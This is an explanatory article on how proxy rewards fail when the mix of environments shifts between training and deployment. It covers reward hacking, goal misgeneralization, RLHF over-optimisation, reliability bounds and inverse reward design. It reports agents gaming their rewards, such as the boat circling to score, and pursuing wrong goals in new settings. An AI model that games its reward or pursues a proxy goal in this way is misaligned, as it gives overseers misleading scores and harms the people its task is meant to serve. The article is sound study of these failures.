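# How a shift in the mix of environments between training and deployment affects proxy reward failure

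## What are a proxy reward and a shift in the mix of environments?

A proxy reward is a measurable score that a designer gives an artificial agent to maximise in place of what the designer wants, which is usually harder to measure. Proxies are common because in most situations, the behaviour that raises the score is also the behaviour the designer wants. In other situations the two differ, and an agent that maximises the score can do useless or damaging things. The damage depends partly on how often those situations occur, which can change between training and deployment, when the agent is used in the world. A change in the proportions of different situations is called a shift in the mix of environments, or mix shift.

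Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: it gives the probability of every action in every state. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less, so that a reward r at step t adds γᵗr to the total for some discount factor γ below 1. Chance affects both the environment and the policy, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, or value. Write V(π, θ) for the value of policy π in environment θ, where an environment is one particular situation, such as a single maze, a level of a game or a user's request. The regret of π in θ is then

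regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

with the maximum taken over all policies π′. In words, it is what the best policy would have earned minus what this one earned.

### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward scores behaviour as the designer wants it scored, and the proxy reward is the one the agent receives. Regret means regret under the true reward unless stated otherwise. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case in which the two rewards differed. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly knocking over the same three targets and timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other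 boats and travelled the wrong way along the track, yet its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order, such as finishing the race and circling the lagoon. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. This severe result depends on a strict definition. One such pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training process would ever arrive at those two policies, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call the definition conservative.

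If almost every proxy can mislead somewhere, hackability cannot separate good proxies from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some "base policy" visits. On this view, a proxy's quality depends on the situations in which it is compared with the true reward, so a designer who has checked a proxy on one mix of situations may know little about how it does on another.

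### Two routes to failure

The boat agent did what it was rewarded for, and the fault lay in the reward. This is the first route to failure, in which the reward is wrong in some environments and an agent that maximises it well behaves badly there.

On the second route, the reward is correct everywhere but the agent still learns the wrong goal. If the intended goal and a simpler goal call for the same behaviour in nearly every training environment, high reward is weak evidence of which one the agent has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent that ran to the end of a game level and ignored the coin that would have earned its reward. The goal such an agent appears to pursue is called a proxy goal. Goal misgeneralization is the failure in which an agent keeps its skills in new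 environments but uses them to pursue the proxy goal.

Reward misspecification, specification gaming, reward hacking and outer misalignment are all names for the first route, and inner misalignment usually means the second. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the specification is incorrect in the first case and underspecified in the second, where several goals fit it equally well on the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the two separately.

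Langosco and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification from goal misgeneralization by how the bad behaviour would score on the training reward. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores high on it, while one with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly because it is pursuing something else.

The test can be hard to apply. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model nevertheless gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. The fine-tuning data may have contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did, which would be the second route. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice,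 which would be the first route. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were just noisy. Shah and colleagues rightly leave the case open, because the model's answer looks the same either way.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and near-synonyms of reward hacking. The distinction matters for the mix of environments, though, because the same remedy affects the two failures differently. Adding more of the environments in which the proxy and the true objective disagree helps on the second route, because the correct reward penalises the proxy goal there. On the first route it may do nothing or make matters worse, because the reward in those environments reinforces the wrong behaviour. The boat agent, for example, failed on the very game it had trained on. Abdel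 Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study the second route in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They assume a reliable reward in exactly these environments, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong there.

The first route does not need a shift, but a shift can expose it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who tests a reward on the scenarios she has in mind, where it produces good behaviour, and then sends the robot into terrain she never considered. Rewards learned from human preferences have the same weakness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats such a reward as a weighted sum of how acceptable an output really is and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the preference data. When the relation between the two changes in deployment, maximising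 the sum can push a system towards outputs that are rich in the spurious feature but no more acceptable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both routes can occur in one system, when a designer specifies the goal imperfectly and the agent then generalises badly from it.

### Environment types and their shares

An environment type is a class of situations grouped by whether the same behaviour is best under both the proxy reward and the true reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. The same path achieves both goals when the cheese is in that corner, but a mouse that heads there may miss the cheese when it is elsewhere.

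They formally define an environment as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the true reward, and as distinguishing otherwise. The definition applies to both a proxy reward that a designer wrote and a proxy goal that an agent learned.

A distinguishing environment makes failure possible but not certain, because only one policy that is optimal under the proxy has to fall short of the best true value. Suppose two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them. The maze is distinguishing because a mouse can pursue the corner perfectly and miss the cheese, but another mouse with the same proxy goal may take the route with the cheese. Some disagreements between the proxy and the true reward are also trivial, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a threshold C. They call an environment C-distinguishing if some policy that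 is optimal under the proxy falls short of the best true value by more than C. When C is zero, every environment belongs to one of the two classes, but when C is above zero, environments with small disagreements belong to neither.

A hazardous environment is a distinguishing environment in which following the proxy causes harm, not just a lower score. Many distinguishing environments are safe.

The training share, α, is the fraction of distinguishing environments that the agent meets in training, and the deployment share, β, is the fraction it meets in deployment. When the concern is harm, both count only hazardous environments. A mix shift is a move from α to β. If the cheese is out of its corner in one training maze in a thousand and in half of the mazes after deployment, then α is 0.001 and β is 0.5. A mouse that always heads for the corner would find the cheese in almost every training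 maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus on shifts where α is close to zero and β is close to one, because the agent can easily learn the wrong goal when α is small, and that goal matters when β is large. The share can also fall. For example, a test set with many rare hazards has a higher share than the deployment it is meant to represent.

### Three ways the mix can change

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) sorts the differences between training and test data into three kinds. The work was on image classifiers, but the scheme also applies to agents.

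The mix can shift when types of environment seen in training become more or less common. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in 25-step episodes, where monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, so situations without them became common. The agent kept gathering shields it no longer needed and collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes.

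Deployment can include a type of environment that was absent from training. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that was designed with grass and dirt in mind but encounters lava.

Features that occur together in training can occur separately in deployment. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

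Wiles and colleagues call these low-data drift, unseen data shift and spurious correlation. With two attributes, say the shape a classifier has to name and the colour that happens to accompany it, the probability of a given shape is

p(shape) = Σ p(shape | colour) p(colour),

where the sum runs over the colours. The first two kinds of shift change p(colour): red becomes common after being rare, or turns up after being absent. The third changes p(shape | colour): squares were nearly always red and now come in every colour. Together these terms describe any shift in the two attributes. Nothing prevents several from moving at once, and *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes up the same three kinds in order to study such combinations.

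Mathematically, an absent type is a rare type with a training probability of zero, but the difference has a large effect on what an agent can learn. If α is one in 10,000, a million training episodes contain about a hundred distinguishing ones, which a method could find and give more weight, whereas an α of zero means there are no such episodes. The same notation covers broken correlations, where the share that changes is the share of environments in which the features disagree, and α may again be zero or just small. However, the agents lack different kinds of experience. The robot has never encountered lava. The maze agent had seen yellow and had seen lines many times, but always together, so its training gave no reason to prefer one over the other.

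The monster example also shows that β can depend partly on the agent's own behaviour. The only outside change to that game was letting it run longer, and the agent caused the rest of the shift by destroying monsters. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer remained. Early on, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilful, it usually chopped down all the trees, creating a scarcity that its earlier training had rarely contained.

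### When a low score is harm

Regret is a limited measure of harm. It is the difference between the best possible result and the agent's actual result, so an agent that does a great deal of good, but less than it could have, still has positive regret. An agent that runs past a coin has high regret because it earns no reward, but it does no damage. OpenAI's boat also has high regret, though OpenAI called its behaviour harmless in a video game, despite the fires and collisions.

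*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes this objection to much of the theoretical literature and proposes measuring instead from the value that would have resulted if nobody had deployed the agent. Any result below that value counts as harm, even if it is far from catastrophic, such as a robot knocking over a vase. Grading harms by severity requires a second reference value.

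Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and lost reward for visiting them in the wrong one. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers substituted a partner that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it lost its skills, got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent would usually have done better by losing its skills than by using them for the wrong goal. In the terms above, a game with the misleading partner is a hazardous environment, while a maze in which the mouse goes without its cheese is only a distinguishing one.

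## How does the share of hazardous environments change the expected harm?

A model with only two types of environment, hazardous and ordinary, is enough to show how the mix affects harm. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

### When the agent stays the same

Suppose an agent has finished training and no longer changes. In deployment, a fraction β of its environments are hazardous. Write h for the conditional harm rate, which is how often the agent does harm in hazardous environments, and g for how often it does harm in all the others. The share of environments in which it does harm is then

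H = βh + (1 − β)g.

Let h be 80 percent and g zero. If 1 percent of environments are hazardous, the agent does harm in 0.8 percent of all environments, and if 30 percent are hazardous, it does harm in 24 percent. Harm rises thirtyfold, although the agent behaves the same way in any given environment. Someone who saw only the two totals could conclude that the agent had got worse.

The relative increase is smaller if the agent also does some harm in ordinary environments. With g at 0.5 percent, the same shift raises total harm from about 1.3 percent to about 24 percent, a factor of 19. If h and g are equal, the mix does not affect total harm.

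The value of h is an average over hazardous environments, although the formula treats it as a constant. Suppose there are two kinds of hazard, and the agent does harm in 90 percent of environments with the first kind and 10 percent of environments with the second. If seven in eight hazardous environments have the first kind, h is 80 percent. If deployment reverses those proportions, h drops to 20 percent. When 30 percent of all environments are hazardous, the agent then does harm in 6 percent of them overall instead of 24 percent. A designer can therefore apply the same h to a new setting only if the mix of hazards stays the same too.

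### When the designer repairs the flaw

Designers usually act when they see harm in training. Suppose the designer draws n training environments independently from a pool in which a fraction α are hazardous. As soon as a hazardous one turns up, she notices the flaw in the proxy and repairs it completely. Each draw misses the hazard with probability 1 − α, so the flaw survives all n draws with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. If L is the expected loss when the flawed agent meets a hazardous environment, the expected harm per environment in deployment is

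β(1 − α)ⁿL.

Without a shift, β equals α. Expected harm is then low for a common hazard, because the flaw behind it almost never survives training, and for a very rare one, because the flaw almost always survives but seldom matters afterwards. Harm is greatest in between. The derivative of α(1 − α)ⁿ is (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹[1 − (n + 1)α], which is zero at α = 1/(n + 1), so the most harmful hazard is one that the designer would expect to meet about once during training.

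A shift can remove this peak. If 30 percent of deployment environments are hazardous whatever the training share was, harm is greatest when the hazard is rarest in training. With 99 training environments, the model gives these values:

| Training share α | Chance that the flaw survives | Expected harm if β = α | Expected harm if β = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.0001L | 0.30L |
| 1% | 37% | 0.0037L | 0.11L |
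| 10% | 0.003% | 0.000003L | 0.000009L |

At a training share of 1 percent, the shift multiplies expected harm by 30, as it did for the fixed agent. At 0.01 percent, the shift multiplies it by 3,000, so a hazard that hardly mattered before the shift becomes the worst of the three.

Software engineers derived the same result for bugs. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that if developers fix every fault as soon as it causes a failure, then after a period of use t, no single fault can add more than 1/(et) to the program's expected failure rate, where e is about 2.718. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, extended the proof to separate tests and found the same peak, which after T tests occurs for a fault that causes one failure in T + 1 tests. For the proxy, expected harm without a shift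 therefore stays below L/(en) however common the hazard is. This bound is useful because it does not depend on α, which is unknown for a hazard that has not yet appeared, and a clean run of n environments is weak evidence about hazards rarer than one in n. But the bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes twice as many environments.

Bishop also calculated how the bound changes when people use a program differently from how its developers tested it. He assumed that a fault is equally likely to be in any line of code and causes failures in proportion to how often that code runs. His example is a program with a common section and two branches, all of the same length. If 99 percent of test runs take one branch but users then divide evenly between the two, the bound rises by a factor of 17. If the test runs divide evenly and 99 percent of users then take one branch, the bound does not rise.

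Testing rare cases more often than users will meet them can, in principle, protect against a later shift. A designer who knows which environments are rare could do the same by raising α above the expected β. Bishop doubts that testers can achieve a perfect balance in most real programs, because of loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another.

### Many rare hazards

A proxy may have many flaws, each exposed by a different kind of hazard. If there are N kinds, no two occur together, and the designer has to repair each flaw separately, expected harm without a shift is the sum of the separate terms,

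L Σ αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)ⁿ,

where αᵢ is the share of environments with hazard i, and L is the same for every kind. The sum stays below NL/(en). Bishop and Bloomfield point out that a program can approach this limit only if all its faults are equally common. If their frequencies vary widely, only one or two faults contribute much at any given time. For faults spread across five orders of magnitude, the limit is 4.2 times the failure rate in the most favourable case.

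The number of kinds of hazard matters even when the total share of hazards does not change. Koopman (2018) compares two self-driving cars, each of which meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles and is tested for a billion miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. It meets every kind about ten times in testing, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. It meets only about 1 percent of them in testing, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises to just 1.01 million miles.

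Before testing, the two cars are equally dangerous and have the same share of hazardous miles, but testing makes one much safer and barely improves the other. The general bound doesn't help with the second car, because it allows one surprise every 27,000 miles, which is worse than the car's record before any repairs. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that so many rare surprises could defeat any simple process of driving, failing and fixing.

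### When repair is imperfect

The repair model also assumes that the designer recognises every hazard she meets. If she notices only one in ten, the flaw survives with probability (1 − α/10)ⁿ. For 99 environments, expected harm then peaks at a hazard share of 10 percent instead of 1 percent, and the peak is ten times higher, at 0.037L. Similarly, Bishop and Bloomfield find that the bound is d times higher for faults that must cause d failures before anyone can diagnose them.

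Missed hazards are a particular problem with proxies. A tester who sees a crash knows that something is wrong, but a flawed proxy often gives a high score in the environments where it fails. OpenAI's boat, for example, scored above the human average. A designer who watches only the score could encounter a hazard many times without fixing anything.

The assumption that environments are drawn independently is also strong. If the 99 environments are nine batches of 11 near-copies, the designer has only nine chances to meet the hazard. At α = 1 percent, the flaw then survives 91 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. Bishop and Bloomfield consider a related case in which users run a program in one mode and then switch to another. The failure rate can jump whenever a new mode begins, but the original bound holds again once the program has spent enough time in every mode.

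A repair can also introduce a new flaw. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that this matters little in the long run, because further use will expose the new flaw too. Their argument does not apply when a designer makes a last repair and deploys the agent without more testing.

When the reward is correct but the agent has learned a proxy goal, the designer has no reward to fix, so the agent has to learn from the hazardous environments it meets. One such environment may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can nearly maximize average training reward and still pursue the proxy goal, so (1 − α)ⁿ is probably too optimistic in this case.

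### Why good average agreement does not rule out disaster

Instead of waiting for a hazard to appear, a designer might accept a proxy if it nearly always agrees with the true reward in a large sample of situations. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that this test guarantees little. In the paper's model, people give every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1, and the agent's own value function serves as the proxy. The designers deploy the agent if the two functions differ in at most a fraction δ of states. The agent then raises the probability of the states it values highly, and an agent with more optimising power raises it further.

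Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if the expected true value falls to its lowest possible level as optimising power grows without limit. This must happen for every starting distribution that gives every state a nonzero probability, and for every optimisation method that meets their definition.

Suppose a world has finitely many states, and people value some more than others but give none the perfect value of 1. A catastrophic proxy can then pass the test as soon as δ is large enough to allow a single wrong state. One such proxy matches the true values everywhere except at the worst state, which it values at 1. That state then has the highest proxy value, so a sufficiently powerful agent will bring it about.

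Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. An agent that agrees with people on the first three of these four states but gives the crash a value of 1 chooses the crash. With 20 two-way switches, there would be more than a million states, so an agent with one wrong value would still agree with people on more than 99.9999 percent of them.

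This result is weaker if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then undervalue every perfect state and overvalue the worst one. If K of M states are perfect and people assign at least three different values, the test rules out all catastrophic proxies when δ is below (K + 1)/M.

No such threshold exists in the continuous version of the model, where states vary smoothly, as the positions of objects do. The designers accept a proxy if the probability that it differs from the true value function by more than a small tolerance is below δ. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists for every true value function, every tolerance and every δ above zero. The main step of the proof is to add a spike of height 1 at the worst state. However strict the test, the spike can be made so narrow that a random sample is very unlikely to hit it.

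The proof assumes that the sample spreads its probability smoothly over the states. Suppose instead that there is a single worst state and the designers test exactly that state. They can then rule out a proxy that drives the true value to its minimum, but proxies that drive it arbitrarily close to the minimum still exist.

The theorem shows that catastrophic proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues stress that it does not show how likely training is to produce one. They call the spiked proxy unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training can produce. Machine learning models appear to tend to learn simple functions, which suggests a distribution that gives simpler functions higher probability, but the probability of a given function depends heavily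 on how one measures simplicity.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives some experimental evidence on how often milder failures occur. The researchers generated many small environments, including grids, trees and worlds with random transitions. For each one, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, optimising the proxy more strongly first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This suggests that the pattern is common, but the figure is not an estimate of catastrophic risk, because it counts falls of any size and because people do not choose proxies at random.

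Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, disaster is the normal result. They assume that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless, while random or simple behaviour leaves the world about as good as it is now. A highly capable agent that pursues almost any fixed goal about outcomes will then do catastrophically badly, unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward might rearrange the whole world.

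If this is right, L in the two-type model grows with the agent's competence, and tests on a weak agent will understate the harm a stronger one could do. But the argument depends on the assumption about outcomes, which would not hold for an agent whose available actions all leave the world roughly as it was. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

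### How optimisation changes the mix

In the railway example, the crash is one of four states before the agent acts and almost the only one afterwards. Like the agent that destroyed all the monsters in its game, the railway agent changed the mix through its own actions. Optimising a proxy tends to shift the mix because the agent seeks out situations where the proxy is high, including those where the proxy is wrong.

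*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example based on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a learned reward. The example, which the paper calls "two-point", has three possible answers to one prompt. As before, the proxy reward is r = wq + (1 − w)s, where q is acceptability (the true objective), s is a spurious feature, and w = 0.6.

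| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Proxy reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy gives its highest reward to the third answer, which is the least acceptable. It still ranks the two common answers correctly, and before training its correlation with acceptability across all three answers is about 0.88. The expected acceptability before training is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743.

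RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ). A smaller λ therefore means stronger optimisation. As λ approaches zero, the model gives only the third answer, and acceptability falls to 0.4. The same formula gives the values in between:

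| Penalty λ | Probability of answer 3 | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2% | 0.743 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.400 |

Moderate optimisation raises acceptability, because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. Acceptability peaks at about 0.86 and falls below its starting value only when λ is under about 0.008. The proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who watched only that number would miss the fall in acceptability.

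A low average error on the training data is weak protection against a shift in environments. Suppose a learned reward is exactly right for 98 percent of the data and too high by 1 for the other 2 percent. Its average error is only 0.02, but if the trained agent ends up entirely in that 2 percent, the average error becomes 1, which is 50 times larger. For an agent that maximises the proxy perfectly, regret is at most the proxy's average error in the situations the agent reaches plus its average error in those the best policy would reach. The training data may contain few examples of either group of situations. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore judges a learned reward by how much true reward the resulting policy earns, instead of by its prediction error on the original data.

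Wang and colleagues describe the same process in large language models, where strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward's training data. Superficial signs of quality can dominate the score for these outputs. One response is to keep updating the reward as the model changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by retraining the reward on the original data, with more weight on examples the current model is more likely to produce. Even occasional retraining gave significantly better results than existing methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

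However, reweighting cannot help with an answer that never appeared in the data. If an answer has a probability of 2 percent, a sample of 50 will miss it 36 percent of the time, by the same formula as before, (1 − α)ⁿ.

Another response is to limit the optimisation. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, agents that choose at random from the top fraction of their options instead of always taking the best. An agent that chooses from the top half can at most double the probability of any option. In the three-answer example, it would give the third answer 4 percent of the time, and expected acceptability would rise to 0.88. If it chose from the top tenth, it would give the third answer 20 percent of the time, and expected acceptability would be 0.80. The same limit applies to rare answers that are unusually good, so a quantilizer loses some of the benefit of optimising.

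## What happens when the designer never saw the hazard?

If a hazard never occurs in training, α is zero, so the chance that a flaw survives, (1 − α)ⁿ, is 1 for every n. More training on the same kinds of environment cannot reveal the flaw, however carefully the designer watches. Any protection has to come from how the agent behaves when it encounters something unfamiliar.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed one such protection, inverse reward design, in 2017. In their lava example, the designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through the lava.

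Their robot instead treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. How much it can infer from that evidence depends on the environments she had in mind. On a map without lava, a reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it heavily lead to the same behaviour, so Alice had no reason to prefer either. A robot with a record of her test maps can work out that the reward's value for lava is unreliable.

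Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. When someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually infer that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". Alice's failure to mention lava would be informative in the same way if her maps had contained any.

### From a written reward to a range of possible rewards

The method assumes that the reward for a route is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass cells and lava cells it crosses. Let u be the weights the designer wrote down and w a candidate for the true weights. Let φ(u) be the average feature totals of a robot that plans with u in the training environment. Then w·φ(u), the sum of each weight times its average feature total, is that robot's average true reward if w is correct.

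Designers make mistakes, so the model gives each possible written reward a probability:

P(u | w) = exp(κ w·φ(u)) / Z(w).

The number κ (β in the original paper) measures the designer's accuracy. At κ = 0 she is equally likely to write any reward, and as κ grows she almost always writes one that produces the best behaviour in training. Z(w) is the sum of exp(κ w·φ(u′)) over every reward u′ she could have written, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

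P(w | u) ∝ P(w) exp(κ w·φ(u)) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability of each candidate before the robot sees the written reward, and the left side is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 points, each step subtracts 1 point, and a lava cell has a true weight of either 0 or −10, with equal prior probability. The training map has no lava. Alice could write a reward that sends the robot along a six-step route worth 14 points, or one that sends it along an eight-step route worth 12. With κ = 1, she writes the better reward with probability e¹⁴/(e¹⁴ + e¹²), or 88 percent. This probability is the same whether the true lava weight is 0 or −10, because neither route touches lava. The robot's posterior therefore equals its prior, one half for each weight.

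The result would be very different if the training map had contained lava. Suppose it had a six-step route across one lava cell and a ten-step route around it, and Alice's reward sent the robot across. She would write such a reward 98 percent of the time if lava were harmless, but only 0.25 percent of the time if its weight were −10. The robot would conclude that lava is almost certainly harmless. If Alice had overlooked the lava, this conclusion would be wrong, and the robot would be more confident in her mistake than if she had never seen lava. The danger is smaller if the robot assumes a less accurate designer. With κ = 0.1, the probability it assigns to the −10 weight falls only from 50 to 37 percent.

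### Planning for the worst case

A range of possible rewards only helps if the robot uses it. Suppose the robot trained without lava now meets the map with the two routes:

| Route | Value if lava weight is 0 | Value if lava weight is −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps, one lava cell | 14 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Ten steps, no lava | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that follows Alice's reward literally compares 14 with 10 and crosses the lava. A robot that maximises the average narrowly prefers the detour. If it gave the −10 weight a probability of 30 percent instead of 50, the average for the lava route would be 11 and it would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging because it is equivalent to planning with a single mean reward, which ignores how uncertain the robot is.

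They use risk-averse planning instead. The robot draws a set of candidate weights from the posterior and chooses the route with the highest worst-case value across them. In the example, the detour's worst value is 10 and the other route's is 4, so the robot takes the detour. It would do so even if the −10 weight had a low probability, as long as that weight was in the sample. At a probability of 30 percent, ten independent draws would miss it about 3 percent of the time. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) relates this rule to Value-at-Risk, a measure from finance, because the worst of a sample lies near a low percentile of the possible values.

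Adding the same constant to every option's features can also change which option has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which is best under any single reward. If the features are shifted so that one option scores zero under every candidate reward, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore subtract a reference value from each candidate reward before comparing them. They tried the value of the starting position, the value of typical behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward the map offers overall.

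Typical training behaviour worked best as the reference in a preliminary comparison. The paper's explanation is that the test maps were similar enough to the training maps for the robot to find a similar route on most of them. This reference may be less useful when the maps differ more.

In the same comparison, taking the worst case separately for every step worked better than taking it once for the whole route. With a separate worst case for each step, one candidate reward function in the sample can penalise lava and another can penalise grass. A single worst case for the whole route requires one candidate that penalises every danger, which a small sample may not contain.

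### Four versions of the lava gridworld

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid on which the robot moves in four directions. They aimed for training maps of 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and test maps of 66.5 percent dirt, 28.5 percent grass and 5 percent lava. Neighbouring cells tended to have the same terrain. They built four versions of the problem.

In the version with a missing penalty, as in the worked example, the robot has a separate feature for each kind of terrain, including lava. The written reward gives lava some weight, but no training map tests that weight.

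In the version with two sensors, each reports grass, dirt or target, and the two always agree in training. At test, one sensor reports a lava cell as the target and the other reports it as grass. Hadfield-Menell describes a case where the designer's reward uses only the sensor that misreads lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. Inverse reward design gives equal probability to a reward that uses the other sensor. When the robot plans for the worst case across these rewards, a cell on which the sensors disagree is worth no more than grass, so the robot goes to the target that both sensors identify.

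The other two versions have no lava feature. Instead, each terrain type produces 50 numbers drawn from its own probability distribution, much as a real surface produces a noisy camera image. The designer values the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In the raw-observation version, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the classifier version, they trained a program to label every cell as target, dirt or grass and based the reward on the label. Lava gets an arbitrary value in both versions because neither the fitted reward nor the classifier was trained on any examples of it.

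The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered lava. A robot using inverse reward design avoided the lava in the missing-penalty version, and in the two-sensor version it entered the deceptive cells less often than the literal robot. Results with raw observations were similar. The classifier version was much harder for every method. With several lava cells on a map, the classifier had a good chance of labelling at least one as the target, which made the literal robot perform worse. The classifier also complicated the inference, because the robot had to recover uncertainty about lava from labels that left out most of the evidence.

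Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show these fractions in a bar chart without printing the values. The scale stops at 40 percent for the versions with direct terrain features and at 80 percent for the other two. The chart supports the direction of the result, but it is hard to judge how precise the differences are because the paper does not state the number of runs. They also chose their planning method by comparing alternatives on the missing-penalty and two-sensor versions, so the results on those versions may be somewhat inflated. The raw-observation result is stronger evidence in this respect.

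The 5 percent figure for lava is a share of cells, and every test map contained some lava. The fractions therefore measure how often harm occurred when lava was present, not how often it would occur in a deployment where lava is rare.

### How several training environments narrow the uncertainty

If lava does occur in training, comparing different maps can narrow down its true weight. Suppose that crossing one lava cell saves 4 steps on one map and 12 steps on another. Alice gives lava a weight of −100 on the first map, so the robot goes around it, and a weight of 0 on the second, so the robot crosses. Both weights are wrong, but if the robot's behaviour is right on both maps, the true weight must be between −12 and −4.

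Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, call this independent reward design. The designer writes a separate reward uᵢ for each training environment Mᵢ, and the posterior multiplies the evidence:

P(w | u₁, …, u_N) ∝ P(w) × P(u₁ | w, M₁) × … × P(u_N | w, M_N).

The product assumes that, given the true reward, what the designer writes for one environment does not affect what she writes for another.

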